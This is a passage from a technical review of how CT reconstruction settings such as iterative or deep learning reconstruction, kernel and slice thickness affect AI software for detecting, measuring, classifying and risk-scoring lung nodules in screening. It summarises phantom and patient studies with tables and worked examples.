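At screening dose, hybrid IR and DLR are both reasonable choices for solid nodules of 5 mm or more, and the detector found all of these even with FBP. A hospital that already sends hybrid IR images to its detector has little reason to switch to DLR for detection alone. It can base the decision on other tasks that use the same images, such as measurement. With MBIR, the detector found more of the 3 mm solid nodules, but these rarely affect follow-up. It also occasionally missed a 12 mm nodule, which is a much more serious fault. MBIR took nearly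 four minutes to compute, compared with about a minute or less for hybrid IR and DLR.

For small ground-glass nodules at screening dose, some noise reduction probably helps. The software found the 5 mm ones in two of 12 chances with FBP and in four to six of 12 with the other methods, though the differences were not statistically significant. A programme that wants to find more of these nodules would do better to choose more sensitive detection software. At 1.76 mGy, sensitivity for ground-glass nodules ranged from 0.51 to 0.92 across the four products that Chen, Gao and colleagues tested, a far wider range than changing the reconstruction produced.

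At ultra-low dose, FBP is the only option to avoid, unless the hospital has shown that its detector tolerates the noise. Hybrid IR and DLR both preserved detection of solid and ground-glass nodules of 8 mm or more. DLR has a slight advantage for 5 mm solid nodules, but the evidence is one nodule at one site. A moderate strength is preferable with both methods, because a 5 mm nodule disappeared with the strongest ASIR-V setting and Viry and colleagues measured a loss of contrast with the strongest DLR setting.

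For small or very faint ground-glass nodules, no reconstruction method compensated for too low a dose. At 0.1 mGy, the Fujifilm detector found no 5 mm ground-glass nodules with any method. In Yao, Su and colleagues' experiment, increasing the dose from 0.1 to 0.33 mSv raised detection of a 5 mm nodule of −630 HU from 0% to at least 90%. Even at 0.5 mSv, the software found well under half of the −800 HU nodules. Yao, Su and colleagues therefore advise against ultra-low-dose CT and recommend a higher dose when screening aims to find nodules this faint.

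## Choosing the reconstruction for measuring nodules

To measure a nodule, software has to locate its edge to within a fraction of a millimetre, so changes in blur, sharpening or noise that hardly affect detection can still alter the measured size. The kernel and slice thickness usually affect measurements more than the choice between iterative and deep learning reconstruction, which makes a clear difference mainly at ultra-low dose. Changing the reconstruction between a scan and its follow-up can make a nodule appear to grow or hide real growth.

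### How software outlines a nodule

Conventional measurement software relies on brightness. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* (Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method in full. The user clicks on a nodule, and the software moves the starting point to the densest spot nearby. From there, it adds connected voxels brighter than a threshold, then fills any holes. The threshold is −400 HU for solid nodules of 100 HU, −750 HU for ground-glass nodules of −630 HU, and −875 HU for ground-glass nodules of −800 HU.

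Voxels at the edge contain both nodule and lung. The software counts only part of each, according to its brightness:

fraction = (HU of voxel − HU of lung) / (HU of nodule − HU of lung)

With lung at −900 HU and a solid nodule at 100 HU, a voxel of −400 HU counts as half nodule. For ground-glass nodules, the tool replaces this straight-line rule with an S-shaped curve. The nodule's volume is the sum of these fractions times the volume of one voxel. Some newer products use a neural network to label the voxels instead, so their response to an unfamiliar texture is harder to predict.

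Blur turns the sharp step at a nodule's edge into a slope. On a flat edge, the point halfway up the slope stays at the true edge, which is a good reason to choose −400 HU for solid nodules. At any other threshold, the measured position of the edge depends on the blur. If the blur is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm for a soft kernel and 0.25 mm for a sharp one, a threshold of −600 HU puts the outline 0.26 mm outside the true edge in the soft image and 0.13 mm outside it in the sharp one. Switching kernels therefore moves each side of the nodule by 0.13 mm and changes the diameter by 0.26 mm.

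Even the halfway threshold underestimates the volume of small nodules, because blur spreads their brightness into a much larger volume around them. With a blur of 0.5 mm and no correction for partly filled voxels, the measured volume is about 8% too low for a 6 mm solid nodule and about a third too low for a 3 mm one.

Sharpening makes the slope at a nodule's edge steeper, so the threshold has less effect on the measured volume. Siddiki and colleagues found that with a lung kernel, the measured volume of solid nodules barely depended on the threshold. With DLR and a standard kernel, small nodules came out too large at low thresholds and too small at high ones.

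However, sharpening amplifies noise, which is a problem for faint nodules. If the lung averages −900 HU with noise of 100 HU, the solid threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and almost no lung voxel exceeds it by chance. But about 7% of lung voxels exceed −750 HU and about 40% exceed −875 HU, so the outline of a very faint nodule can leak into the surrounding lung. Siddiki and colleagues added a safeguard that detects implausibly large outlines and tightens the threshold.

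### How a small shift can pass for growth

Soliman measured an average change of 0.27 mm in nodule diameter between a soft and a sharp kernel. Adding 0.27 mm to the diameter of a 6 mm nodule raises its calculated volume from 113 to 129 mm³, an increase of 14% without any growth, because (6.27/6)³ = 1.14.

*Accuracy of two deep learning–based reconstruction methods* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2022) cites a variation of about 5 to 25% in volume between scans of the same nodule on the same day. Radiologists therefore usually count a change below 25% as no growth. An extra error of 14% is more than half of that threshold.

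Suppose a 6 mm nodule really grows by 25% in six months, a doubling time of about 565 days. If the second reconstruction adds 0.27 mm to the measured diameter, the software measures growth of 41% and a doubling time of about 365 days, which is below the European 400-day limit for referral. If the second reconstruction instead subtracts 0.27 mm, a nodule that really grows by 40%, with a doubling time of 375 days, appears to have grown by only 24%.

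Lung-RADS is less sensitive to such shifts when radiologists measure growth by diameter. According to *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules of the Australian screening programme, Lung-RADS defines growth as an increase of more than 1.5 mm in mean diameter within 12 months. A shift of 0.27 mm is less than a fifth of that threshold. But Lung-RADS also has a slow-growth category for nodules that enlarge over several scans without reaching the threshold, and a change of reconstruction could contribute to the appearance of slow growth.

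The same definition sets the threshold for volume growth at 2 mm³. That is roughly the volume of a sphere 1.5 mm across, and a 6 mm nodule grows by that much when its diameter increases by less than 0.04 mm. No reconstruction gives measurements that repeatable, so the European percentages are a better guide for measuring volume growth.

### Soft and sharp images of the same scans

The kernel also affected measured nodule size in the paired reconstructions that Soliman used to test detector confidence, which covered 155 nodules from the US National Lung Screening Trial. One reconstruction in each pair used a soft Siemens kernel (B30f) and the other a very sharp one (B80f). The diameters that the MONAI detector reported differed by 0.27 mm on average between the two, and eight nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 or 8 mm boundary used in both the Fleischner rules and Lung-RADS.

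Soliman then analysed a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, and counted a change of category only if the measurement shifted by more than 0.41 mm, the variation expected between repeat scans. Of the nodules between 6 and 10 mm, 12% still changed category (95% confidence interval 6 to 19%), compared with 5.9% of those between 3 and 6 mm and none above 10 mm.

The average kernel effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between scans, so for most nodules the kernel is not the main source of error. But it changes the recommended follow-up for a minority of nodules whose measurements are near a cutoff. Changing the kernel made some measurements larger and others smaller, so a hospital can't correct for a new kernel by subtracting a constant.

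The true effect in clinical software could be larger or smaller. The MONAI detector draws a box around each nodule instead of tracing its edge, so a change of kernel may affect its diameters differently from those of dedicated measurement software. B30f and B80f also differ greatly in sharpness, and a switch between more similar kernels would probably matter less. But to avoid matching two different structures, Soliman excluded pairs in the larger set whose sizes differed by more than 2 mm, which may have removed some of the largest errors.

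In a simulation, Soliman altered about 180 public scans one property at a time. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence but did not change the measured nodule size. A simulated change of kernel altered the size without affecting the confidence. If clinical products behave the same way, a hospital that checks only detection after changing the kernel will miss the effect on measurement.

The simulation was not calibrated, so it supports the pattern of the results better than the sizes of the effects. The simulated kernel shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times the real effect, but changed fine texture only about an eighth as much as the real kernels. Soliman tested a single detector on mostly solid nodules. Noise may well affect the measured size of ground-glass nodules, whose edges stand out much less from the noise.

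### Neural denoising at a tenth of the dose

Chen, Liu and Yang also measured nodules in their comparison of seven denoising networks. They used AVIEW LCS, a commercial product from Coreline Soft, with its measurements on the full-dose images as the reference. The table shows the average difference from that reference at a simulated tenth of the dose. The ranges cover the seven networks.

| Measurement | Solid, no denoising | Solid, denoised | Subsolid, no denoising | Subsolid, denoised |
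|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 2.1% | 1.4–1.5% | 15.4% | 7.5–15.9% |
| Volume | 6.0% | 4.4–4.7% | 40.2% | 17.5–29.3% |
| Mean HU | 24.4% | 8.5–15.3% | 10.7% | 6.1–8.3% |

For solid nodules, size errors were small even without denoising. Every network reduced them slightly, and agreement with the full-dose Lung-RADS category improved. Errors were most frequent with TransCT, the largest of the seven networks.

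Measurements of subsolid nodules had more room to improve, and every network reduced the error in volume, but none improved agreement on the Lung-RADS category. Chen, Liu and Yang suggest that smoothing introduces a bias, which matters more when contrast is low and can cancel the benefit of less noise. The category of a part-solid nodule also depends on its solid core, and measuring the whole nodule more accurately does not guarantee a more accurate measurement of the core.

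No network was best for both solid and subsolid nodules. CNN10, DUGAN and ResNet gave relatively good agreement for solid nodules but relatively poor agreement for subsolid ones. WGANVGG had the smallest error in subsolid volume, although it ranked last for pixel accuracy around the nodules. These rankings are based on so few nodules that they could easily change in a larger sample.

Some subsolid nodules appeared or vanished depending on the denoising network. Changing the network between two scans can therefore make an old nodule look new, or hide it on the later scan so that the software can't compare its size.

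### Deep learning reconstruction in phantoms and in patients

In most phantom studies, volume errors are smaller with DLR than with IR. Kim and colleagues placed four solid and six ground-glass spheres in a chest phantom and scanned it at four doses on a GE scanner. They reconstructed the scans with ASIR-V at 70% and with TrueFidelity at high strength, and tested the image-domain denoiser ClariCT.AI. All images used a lung kernel and 1.25 mm slices. The table gives the mean error as a percentage of the true volume.

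| Dose (mGy) | Solid, ASIR-V | Solid, TrueFidelity | Solid, ClariCT.AI | Ground-glass, ASIR-V | Ground-glass, TrueFidelity | Ground-glass, ClariCT.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.39 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.39 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.62 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.20 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 20.8 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

For solid nodules of 5 mm or more, the three methods did not differ significantly at any dose. The benefit was for the 3 mm solid nodule and the ground-glass nodules. TrueFidelity measured ground-glass nodules more accurately than solid ones, which is surprising because faint edges are normally harder to find. The two radiologists could adjust the threshold when an outline looked wrong. They seldom did, but fully automatic software may still do worse.

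In *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality*, D'hondt, Franck and colleagues (2024) used less regular nodules and allowed no corrections. They 3D-printed 18 solid nodules of 4 to 9 mm, which were smooth, lobulated or spiculated (with spikes radiating from the edge), and scanned them in a phantom at six doses from 0.20 to 6.04 mGy. Five radiologists clicked on each nodule, and GE's Lung VCAR software drew the outline.

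At the three doses below 1 mGy, replacing ASIR-V with TrueFidelity reduced the volume error by up to 33% with a soft kernel and up to 52% with a lung kernel. These are relative reductions, so a fall in error from 10% to 5% would be a 50% reduction. The reference volumes came from an 11 mGy scan reconstructed with ASIR-V. If anything, this should have favoured ASIR-V, which makes TrueFidelity's advantage more convincing.

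With the soft kernel, DLR's low setting gave larger errors than ASIR-V at three of the six doses, and the results for lobulated and spiculated nodules were mixed. The kernel affected the error more than either the algorithm or the dose did. At every dose and with every algorithm, errors were larger with the lung kernel than with the soft one. DLR therefore helped most with the noisier lung kernel, and a hospital could also reduce the error by choosing a softer kernel.

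Studies of patients can show how well two measurements agree, but not which is right, because nobody knows a nodule's true volume. In *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024) scanned 40 patients twice in succession, at 0.96 and 0.12 mGy. Lung VCAR measured 26 nodules in all three image series they compared, again without manual correction. The third column gives the range expected to contain 95% of the differences.

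| Comparison | Mean difference (mm³) | Range (mm³) | Nodules that differed by over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIR-V and TrueFidelity, same 0.96 mGy scan | 7.3 | −63.9 to 78.5 | 2 of 26 |
| TrueFidelity at 0.96 and at 0.12 mGy | −3.5 | −85.6 to 78.7 | 3 of 26 |
| ASIR-V at 0.96 and TrueFidelity at 0.12 mGy | 3.9 | −33.9 to 41.6 | 4 of 26 |

Reconstructing the same scan differently changed the volumes almost as much as a second scan at an eighth of the dose did. Diameters were even less stable. Five of the 26 nodules changed by more than 1.5 mm along the horizontal axis between the two reconstructions, and Lung-RADS counts a change of that size as growth. Lung-RADS averages two axes, which should reduce such errors.

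The smallest nodule measured 25 mm³ with ASIR-V and 53 mm³ with TrueFidelity on the same scan, and 60 mm³ with TrueFidelity at the lower dose. A radiologist who compared the ASIR-V volume with either TrueFidelity volume would conclude that the nodule had more than doubled in size. It was small enough to stay in category 2 regardless, and none of the 12 nodules without calcium changed category in any series. But ten of the 12 were in category 2, so the study had little chance of detecting changes in category among nodules near the boundaries.

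The results from these patients neither confirm nor refute the main benefit found in phantoms, because only one of the 26 nodules was subsolid and 14 were calcified, which makes them dense and easy to outline.

Switching to a more accurate reconstruction during follow-up can still distort the measured growth of a nodule. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the volume error for a 5 mm nodule of −800 HU at 1.39 mGy was 28% with ASIR-V and 3% with TrueFidelity. They report the size of the errors but not their direction. If ASIR-V gave too small a volume, a hospital that switched from ASIR-V to TrueFidelity between two scans would measure growth of more than a third in a nodule that had not changed.

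Switching between the older reconstruction methods, FBP and IR, may have mattered less. *Will I change nodule management recommendations if I change my CAD system?* (Peters, Christe and colleagues, 2023) cites a phantom study in which the two gave nearly identical volumes. That study used measurement software from before the AI era, and Peters and colleagues call for a repeat with current products.

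### Kernel, slice thickness and nodule size

Siddiki and colleagues built their measurement tool so that hospitals could compare reconstruction settings without relying on a manufacturer's software. Their phantom held 15 spheres of five diameters, from 3 to 12 mm, and three densities. They scanned it at 1.5 mGy on a GE scanner, tested 13 reconstruction settings, and repeated each measurement four times after moving the phantom slightly. They accepted an average error within about 20%.

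The table shows six of the settings, all with slices 0.625 mm apart. The first number is the average percentage error in volume, which is negative if the measured volumes were too small on average. The number in brackets is the root-mean-square error, in which errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. IR means ASIR-V at 80%, and DLR means TrueFidelity at high strength. The ground-glass results leave out the 3 mm nodules.

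| Slice thickness, method, kernel, field of view | Solid | Ground-glass, −630 HU | Ground-glass, −800 HU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 mm, IR, lung, 36 cm | 0.0 (2.4) | 0.6 (6.4) | −16.4 (19.3) |
| 0.625 mm, IR, standard, 36 cm | −2.9 (3.5) | −4.4 (6.1) | −14.9 (15.3) |
| 0.625 mm, DLR, standard, 36 cm | −3.4 (3.9) | −5.6 (6.6) | −12.1 (14.1) |
| 2.5 mm, IR, lung, 36 cm | 5.9 (6.2) | −5.0 (7.2) | −22.8 (23.7) |
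| 2.5 mm, IR, standard, 36 cm | −7.1 (7.3) | −14.6 (14.7) | −26.5 (27.5) |
| 1.25 mm, IR, lung, 18 cm | −0.7 (2.0) | 5.8 (7.0) | 110.3 (105.7) |

Nodule size and kernel had the strongest effects on the average error. The choice of kernel mattered less with thin slices. Changing from the standard to the lung kernel increased the measured volume of solid nodules by about 3% with 0.625 mm slices and by 14% with 2.5 mm slices. For a 6 mm nodule, a 14% increase in volume is equivalent to a 0.27 mm increase in diameter.

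A setting's accuracy for one nodule type does not reliably predict its accuracy for another. The last setting in the table, an 18 cm field of view with the lung kernel, produced the most accurate volumes for solid nodules but more than doubled the measured volume of the faintest ground-glass nodules. The small field of view gives smaller pixels, which contain more noise. The lung kernel amplifies that noise, and the nodule's outline spreads into the surrounding lung.

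No setting measured 3 mm ground-glass nodules reliably. The average error exceeded 50% for those at −630 HU, and the software sometimes marked only a few voxels of the faintest ones or failed altogether. Errors in nodules this small rarely affect follow-up.

Siddiki and colleagues found that DLR made no significant difference to the average error. This need not contradict D'hondt and colleagues, who found that DLR helped most below 1 mGy and with a lung kernel, because Siddiki and colleagues scanned at 1.5 mGy and tested DLR only with the standard kernel.

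The two studies disagree about which kernel gives smaller errors for solid nodules, with one favoring the lung kernel and the other the soft kernel. The difference is probably due to the software. A threshold at the halfway point benefits from a steep edge, while noise may affect other methods more. The kernel matters, but no kernel is best for every product. *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis*, a systematic review, reports that 10 of 13 studies found a significant kernel effect. In the four-system phantom study by Chen, Gao and colleagues, mean volume errors ranged from 9.7% to 33.1% between products, and the sharp kernel affected the products in opposite directions.

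Slice spacing matters mainly when slices are thick. Slices overlap when their spacing is smaller than their thickness, and this gives finer detail along the length of the body. The systematic review describes one study in which non-overlapping slices of 2.5 and 3.75 mm led to overestimated nodule volumes, and another in which overlapping 1 mm slices brought no significant benefit.

For measurement at screening dose, the evidence favours slices of 1.25 mm or less and the kernel that the measurement software requires, with either IR or DLR. Below 1 mGy, DLR is the better choice, particularly with a lung kernel. Siddiki and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same phantom they used for testing, and their nodules were uniform spheres, so real nodules will have larger errors than those in the table. The comparison between settings should be more reliable than the error sizes, because every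 setting was tested on the same nodules.

### Follow-up scans

For follow-up, consistency matters more than a small gain in accuracy. An error that makes a nodule 10% too small on both scans cancels out when the software calculates growth, but an error on only one scan does not. *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry*, a study that repeated scans after a short break, names the reconstruction algorithm and slice thickness as the main causes of variation between scans. It advises keeping all scan and reconstruction settings the same where possible. A hospital should therefore record the reconstruction method and its strength, kernel, slice thickness and spacing, and field of view, and reuse these settings for the next scan.

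The label in the image file is not enough to confirm that the reconstructions match. Soliman found FBP and IR images with the same kernel label, "STANDARD", although software could distinguish them by their pixels.

The measurement software should stay the same too. Yoo and colleagues measured 17 nodules on the same images with Lung VCAR and another product, LuCAS. The range expected to contain 95% of the differences between the two products ran from −147 to 163 mm³, about twice as wide as the range for differences between ASIR-V and TrueFidelity. Chen, Gao and colleagues also recommend using one product for both screening and follow-up.

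A hospital that updates its scanner or changes its protocol may no longer use the old reconstruction routinely. If the scanner still offers the old settings, the technologist can reconstruct the new scan twice, once with the old settings and once with the new ones. The radiologist measures growth on the old-style images and keeps the new-style images as the baseline for the next visit. The second reconstruction needs no extra radiation, but the technologist has to make it before the scanner deletes the raw data.

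If the patient has moved to a scanner from another manufacturer, an identical reconstruction may not exist. The slice thickness, spacing and field of view can still match, and the kernel can come close. In *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening*, Jordan and Misseldine (2025) used a standard phantom to measure the sharpness and noise texture of many kernels on six scanner models from three manufacturers. They then chose a reference kernel and found its closest match on each of the other scanners. Matching kernels by these measurements is more reliable than matching them by name, because each manufacturer chooses its own names.

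Erdal, Demirer and colleagues (2019), in *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible*, advise changing only one setting at a time if a change is unavoidable. Their evidence on volume covers only slice thickness. They measured 23 nodules at eight thicknesses, and volumes were on average 7% larger with 1.5 mm slices than with 5 mm slices. They also varied the kernel and the dose, but only to study texture.

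When the two scans don't match, the current version of the software should measure both again, and the radiologist should compare the outlines as well as the volumes. *Defining growth in small pulmonary nodules using volumetry* suggests using the 25% threshold in this situation. This is only a minimum, since two of the 26 nodules in the study by Yoo and colleagues changed by more than 25% when only the reconstruction differed. If a small nodule's measured growth is close to a cut-off, another scan with the new settings gives a fair comparison, but the patient has to wait for the answer.

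## Choosing the reconstruction for nodule type and cancer risk

Software that classifies a nodule as solid or ground-glass, or estimates its cancer risk, relies on the nodule's brightness and texture as well as its size. Reconstruction changes the brightness and texture. In one commercial system, a very sharp kernel barely affected detection but made most of the type labels wrong. The AUC of cancer risk models has mostly stayed about the same when the kernel or slice thickness changed, but individual scores can still change, which matters if a hospital acts on a fixed cut-off.

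### A sharp kernel and the nodules that decide follow-up

*Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* tested AVIEW LCS, the Coreline Soft product that Chen, Liu and Yang used for their measurements. Mao and colleagues ran it on low-dose scans, all from one Siemens scanner, of 300 consecutive participants in a Tianjin screening trial.

Follow-up in screening usually depends on one nodule per person. Mao and colleagues call it the risk-dominant nodule and define it as the one with the largest solid part, counting only solid and part-solid nodules of at least 30 mm³. Calcified nodules do not count, because calcium is usually a sign of an old, healed infection. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the 300 people had a risk-dominant nodule.

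The software analysed four versions of each scan. The soft kernel was B30f, the medium-soft kernel was D45f, and the very sharp kernel was B80f. Soliman compared B30f and B80f. In the table, sensitivity is the share of the 111 people in whom the software reported a risk-dominant nodule. Type agreement covers the 53 to 62 nodules per version that the software found and ranked as the person's largest.

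| Kernel and slice thickness | Found the radiologists' nodule | Agreed on its type | Sensitivity per scan | Specificity per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft, 1 mm | 87.4% | 87.7% | 77.5% | 87.3% |
| Very sharp, 1 mm | 82.0% | 17.7% | 31.5% | 91.0% |
| Medium-soft, 2 mm | 83.8% | 78.2% | 74.8% | 85.2% |
| Soft, 2 mm | 84.7% | 60.4% | 74.8% | 85.7% |

With the very sharp kernel, the software found only six fewer of the 111 nodules than with the medium-soft one, a difference that could be due to chance. But it reported no risk-dominant nodule in 76 of the 111 people. In 58 of these, it had found the right nodule but wrongly labelled it calcified, which removed it from the count and made the scan negative. A person with a negative scan waits for the next screening round instead of having an earlier follow-up. If the software had labelled those 58 nodules correctly, its sensitivity would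 have been about 84%, higher than with the medium-soft kernel.

On the medium-soft images, the software classified none of the compared nodules as calcified. Mao and colleagues do not explain how it detects calcium, but calcium is very bright, and a sharp kernel makes the brightest voxels brighter. For example, the software might classify a nodule as calcified when enough of its voxels exceed 200 HU. In a soft-tissue nodule of 50 HU, noise of 30 HU would put almost no voxels above that threshold, while noise of 150 HU would put 16% above it. Some sharp kernels also exaggerate edges, which would push more voxels over the threshold.

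Soft images caused the opposite error. With the soft kernel and 2 mm slices, the software labelled 16 of 53 nodules as ground-glass although the radiologists had called them solid. With the medium-soft kernel at the same thickness, it did so for 8 of 55. Blur probably lowered the HU values of the smaller nodules. Under Lung-RADS, this mistake would postpone the next scan of a 10 mm solid nodule from three months to a year. Sensitivity per scan was the same with both kernels, perhaps because a scan counted as correct if the software reported any qualifying nodule, even if the radiologists had identified a different one.

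Slice thickness mattered less, and going from 1 to 2 mm with the medium-soft kernel did not significantly change any result. Agreement on nodule type still fell by almost ten percentage points, and with fewer than 60 nodules in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference of that size. Mao and colleagues made the 2 mm images by reformatting the 1 mm ones and tested nothing thicker.

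The study provides little evidence on part-solid nodules, whose type is the hardest to judge. Only five of the nodules compared in each version were part-solid, and the software labelled at most two of them correctly. The comparison also favours the medium-soft kernel, because the radiologists judged nodule type on medium-soft images. That advantage is very unlikely to explain why the software called 46 solid nodules calcified on the sharp images and none on the medium-soft ones.

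A hospital could easily make this mistake, because the trial's radiologists used the very sharp 1 mm series to measure nodule volume. A hospital that reasonably assumed measurement needs sharp edges, and sent the software that series, would have lost more than half of the software's sensitivity. Mao and colleagues advise against giving the software hard-kernel images and recommend the kernel that radiologists use to judge nodule type. Soliman found that switching between a soft and a very sharp kernel also changes measured size, but this moves far fewer nodules into another category than the labelling error did. If a product takes only one series for all its tasks, the series should therefore suit the labelling step. Other products may recognise calcium differently, so a sharp kernel may not cause the same error in them.

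### Why texture features are fragile

AVIEW classifies nodules as solid, part-solid or ground-glass with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The trees use five radiomic features, which are numbers that software calculates from the voxels inside a nodule's outline. Many cancer-risk models also use such features. Shape features describe the outline, first-order features, such as the mean, describe the HU values regardless of position, and texture features describe how the values vary from one voxel to the next.

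A common texture feature is called contrast. The software sorts HU values into numbered bins and averages (i − j)² over all pairs of neighbouring voxels, where i and j are their bin numbers. A tumour with dense and less dense parts should have a higher contrast than a uniform nodule. But noise also makes neighbouring voxels differ. In a perfectly uniform nodule, the contrast is roughly

2σ²(1 − ρ)/w²

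where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ρ is the correlation between the noise in neighbouring voxels and w is the bin width. With bins of 25 HU, noise of 50 HU and a correlation of 0.2, the contrast is 6.4. If another reconstruction lowers the noise to 20 HU and makes it coarser, with a correlation of 0.6, the contrast is 0.5. The texture feature has fallen to less than a tenth, although the tissue and its mean HU are unchanged. A model that learned to associate high contrast with cancer would give the smoother image a lower risk.

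Emaminejad and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility of lung nodule radiomic features*, measured how many features remain reproducible under such changes. They took the raw data of 89 screening patients, each with a solid nodule larger than 4 mm, and added noise to simulate 50, 25 and 10% of the original dose. They reconstructed all four versions with a form of FBP, using three kernels and slices of 0.6, 1 and 2 mm, which gave 36 images per patient. They calculated 226 features for each nodule and counted a feature as reproducible if its concordance coefficient was at least 0.9, where 1 means perfect agreement.

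Only 17 features were reproducible when the dose changed and 18 when the kernel changed. Slice thickness had the largest effect, with at most five reproducible features in any comparison. No feature was reproducible across all 36 images. For more than half of the features, the effect of a kernel depended on the dose or the slice thickness, so a correction worked out at one dose may fail at another.

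Newer results are somewhat better but follow the same order. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of CT acquisition settings on the stability of radiomic features*, calculated 1,394 features for 1,227 nodules on a United Imaging scanner. Under a looser limit for stability, an agreement of at least 0.8, 36% of the features were stable across six kernels, 32% when the image matrix changed from 512 to 1,024 pixels per side, and only 7% across slice thicknesses of 1, 3 and 5 mm. Zhou and colleagues drew each nodule's outline once and copied it to the other images, so the instability came from the voxel values and not from differences in the outline.

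Where the images were retrieved from also had some effect. When Zhou and colleagues took the same series from the hospital's picture archive instead of the scanner console, 83% of the features were stable, so the archived copies apparently differed from the originals. Wavelet features, which software calculates after splitting an image into coarse and fine detail, were the least stable type, probably because most of the noise is in the fine detail.

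### When a model ranks nodules well but misses the cancers

A model may still work well with unstable features, because it can combine them in ways that cancel some of the changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also built models to classify nodules as benign or malignant. They trained them on 184 nodules from a screening programme and 1,192 from surgical patients, half of them malignant. They tested the models on 48 other nodules, 24 of them malignant, using ten versions of the same scans. A score above 0.5 counted as malignant.

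The table compares a model that could choose from all features with one restricted to the 73 features that were stable under every change. Unless stated otherwise, the images have 1 mm slices and 1,024 pixels per side.

| Images | All features: AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Stable features: AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp kernel (reference) | 0.737 | 0.108 | 0.967 | 0.703 | 0.583 | 0.658 |
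| Sharp kernel, 512 pixels | 0.762 | 0.483 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.658 |
| Sharp kernel, 5 mm slices | 0.647 | 0.042 | 0.992 | 0.700 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Very sharp kernel | 0.742 | 0.034 | 0.992 | 0.711 | 0.492 | 0.783 |
| Soft kernel | 0.709 | 0.017 | 0.992 | 0.699 | 0.592 | 0.675 |

On the reference images, the model with all features had an AUC of 0.737 but identified only 11% of the cancers. It ranked the nodules moderately well but gave nearly all of them scores below 0.5. Using a smaller pixel matrix, with nothing else changed, raised its sensitivity to 48% but its AUC by only 0.025. All the screening scans in the training data had 512 pixels per side, so the smaller matrix probably made the test images more like the training images.

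Reporting only the AUC would have hidden most of this effect. It would also have hidden the effect of the very sharp kernel, which reduced sensitivity from 11% to 3% without changing the AUC.

The model with stable features had a similar AUC on every version and found between 49 and 63% of the cancers. Some of this consistency was built in, because Zhou and colleagues had picked the features for their agreement across these same reconstructions, in a dataset that included the 48 test nodules. Restricting the model to stable features also lowered its AUC in cross-validation on the training data, from 0.858 to 0.828, probably because some unstable features help predict cancer. With only 24 cancers in the test, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fourfold change in sensitivity from a change of matrix is large enough to take seriously.

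Commercial malignancy software also relies on fixed cut-offs. Herber, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence models for pulmonary nodule classification*, tested three products on 158 nodules diagnosed by biopsy or surgery. One product classifies nodules that score below 19% as benign and those above 62% as malignant, and another uses limits of 0.1 and 0.9. Scores in between count as intermediate risk. The vendors did not adjust these limits to the local population.

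The three products put between 22 and 39% of nodules in the intermediate group. A shift of a few points in the score would relabel any nodule close to a limit, for instance from intermediate at 60% to malignant at 64%. Herber and colleagues did not compare kernels. They found a link between slice thickness and correct classification in one product, but a regression analysis did not confirm it. The two products that gave enough results to assess had AUCs of only 0.63 and 0.57, so the choice of reconstruction was not the main problem for these difficult hospital cases.

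### Sybil: similar rankings, different scores

Sybil is a freely available neural network that estimates a person's lung cancer risk from a single low-dose scan. It analyses the whole scan and does not need marked nodules or clinical data. It outputs the cumulative risk after each of the next six years. According to *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, Sybil uses the thinnest axial series of each scan. This rule does not determine which series to use when a protocol produces a soft and a sharp series of the same thickness.

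Two studies from 2024 appear to disagree about how much the choice of reconstruction matters. *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (Simon, Mikhael and colleagues, 2024) used scans from the US National Lung Screening Trial. It compared pairs of series that had the same tube settings, spacing and field of view but differed in either the kernel or the slice thickness. The table gives the AUC for predicting cancer within one year.

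| Comparison | Pairs | AUC | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and bone kernel | 1,049 | 0.84 and 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Standard and lung kernel | 1,961 | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 2 mm and 5 mm slices | 1,288 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.68 |

The AUC was practically the same within each pair. The values in the top row are lower, but they come from a different set of scans, so they are not evidence that Sybil works badly with the standard kernel. The top-row comparison is also the least certain of the three, because the 95% confidence interval for the standard kernel, 0.70 to 0.99, is too wide to rule out a substantial loss in AUC.

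When Simon and colleagues combined settings, a lung kernel with 2 mm slices did give better predictions for years two to four than a bone kernel with 2.5 mm slices (P = 0.03). Cancers that appear after several years have often left only faint signs on the first scan, or none, so later predictions may well be more sensitive to the image. But Simon and colleagues built these combinations from the settings that had performed best and worst, so the P value is weaker evidence than it looks. Sybil's developers had also trained it on scans from the same trial, which probably included similar kernels. Its AUC could be less stable on images from newer scanners.

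In *Exploring the Impact of Acquisition and Reconstruction Parameters*, Zhuang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the raw data of 169 low-dose scans with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel, each at slice thicknesses of 1 and 2 mm, and ran Sybil on all six versions. The same person's predicted risk varied with both kernel and slice thickness. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the features Sybil extracts can be sensitive to subtle differences in reconstruction.

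Both findings can be true of the same model. In an invented example, six people have a scan, and three develop cancer within a year. The hospital offers further tests to anyone with a score of 2% or more. A new kernel then lowers every score by about 40%.

| Person | Cancer within a year | Score, old kernel | Score, new kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.0% | 2.4% |
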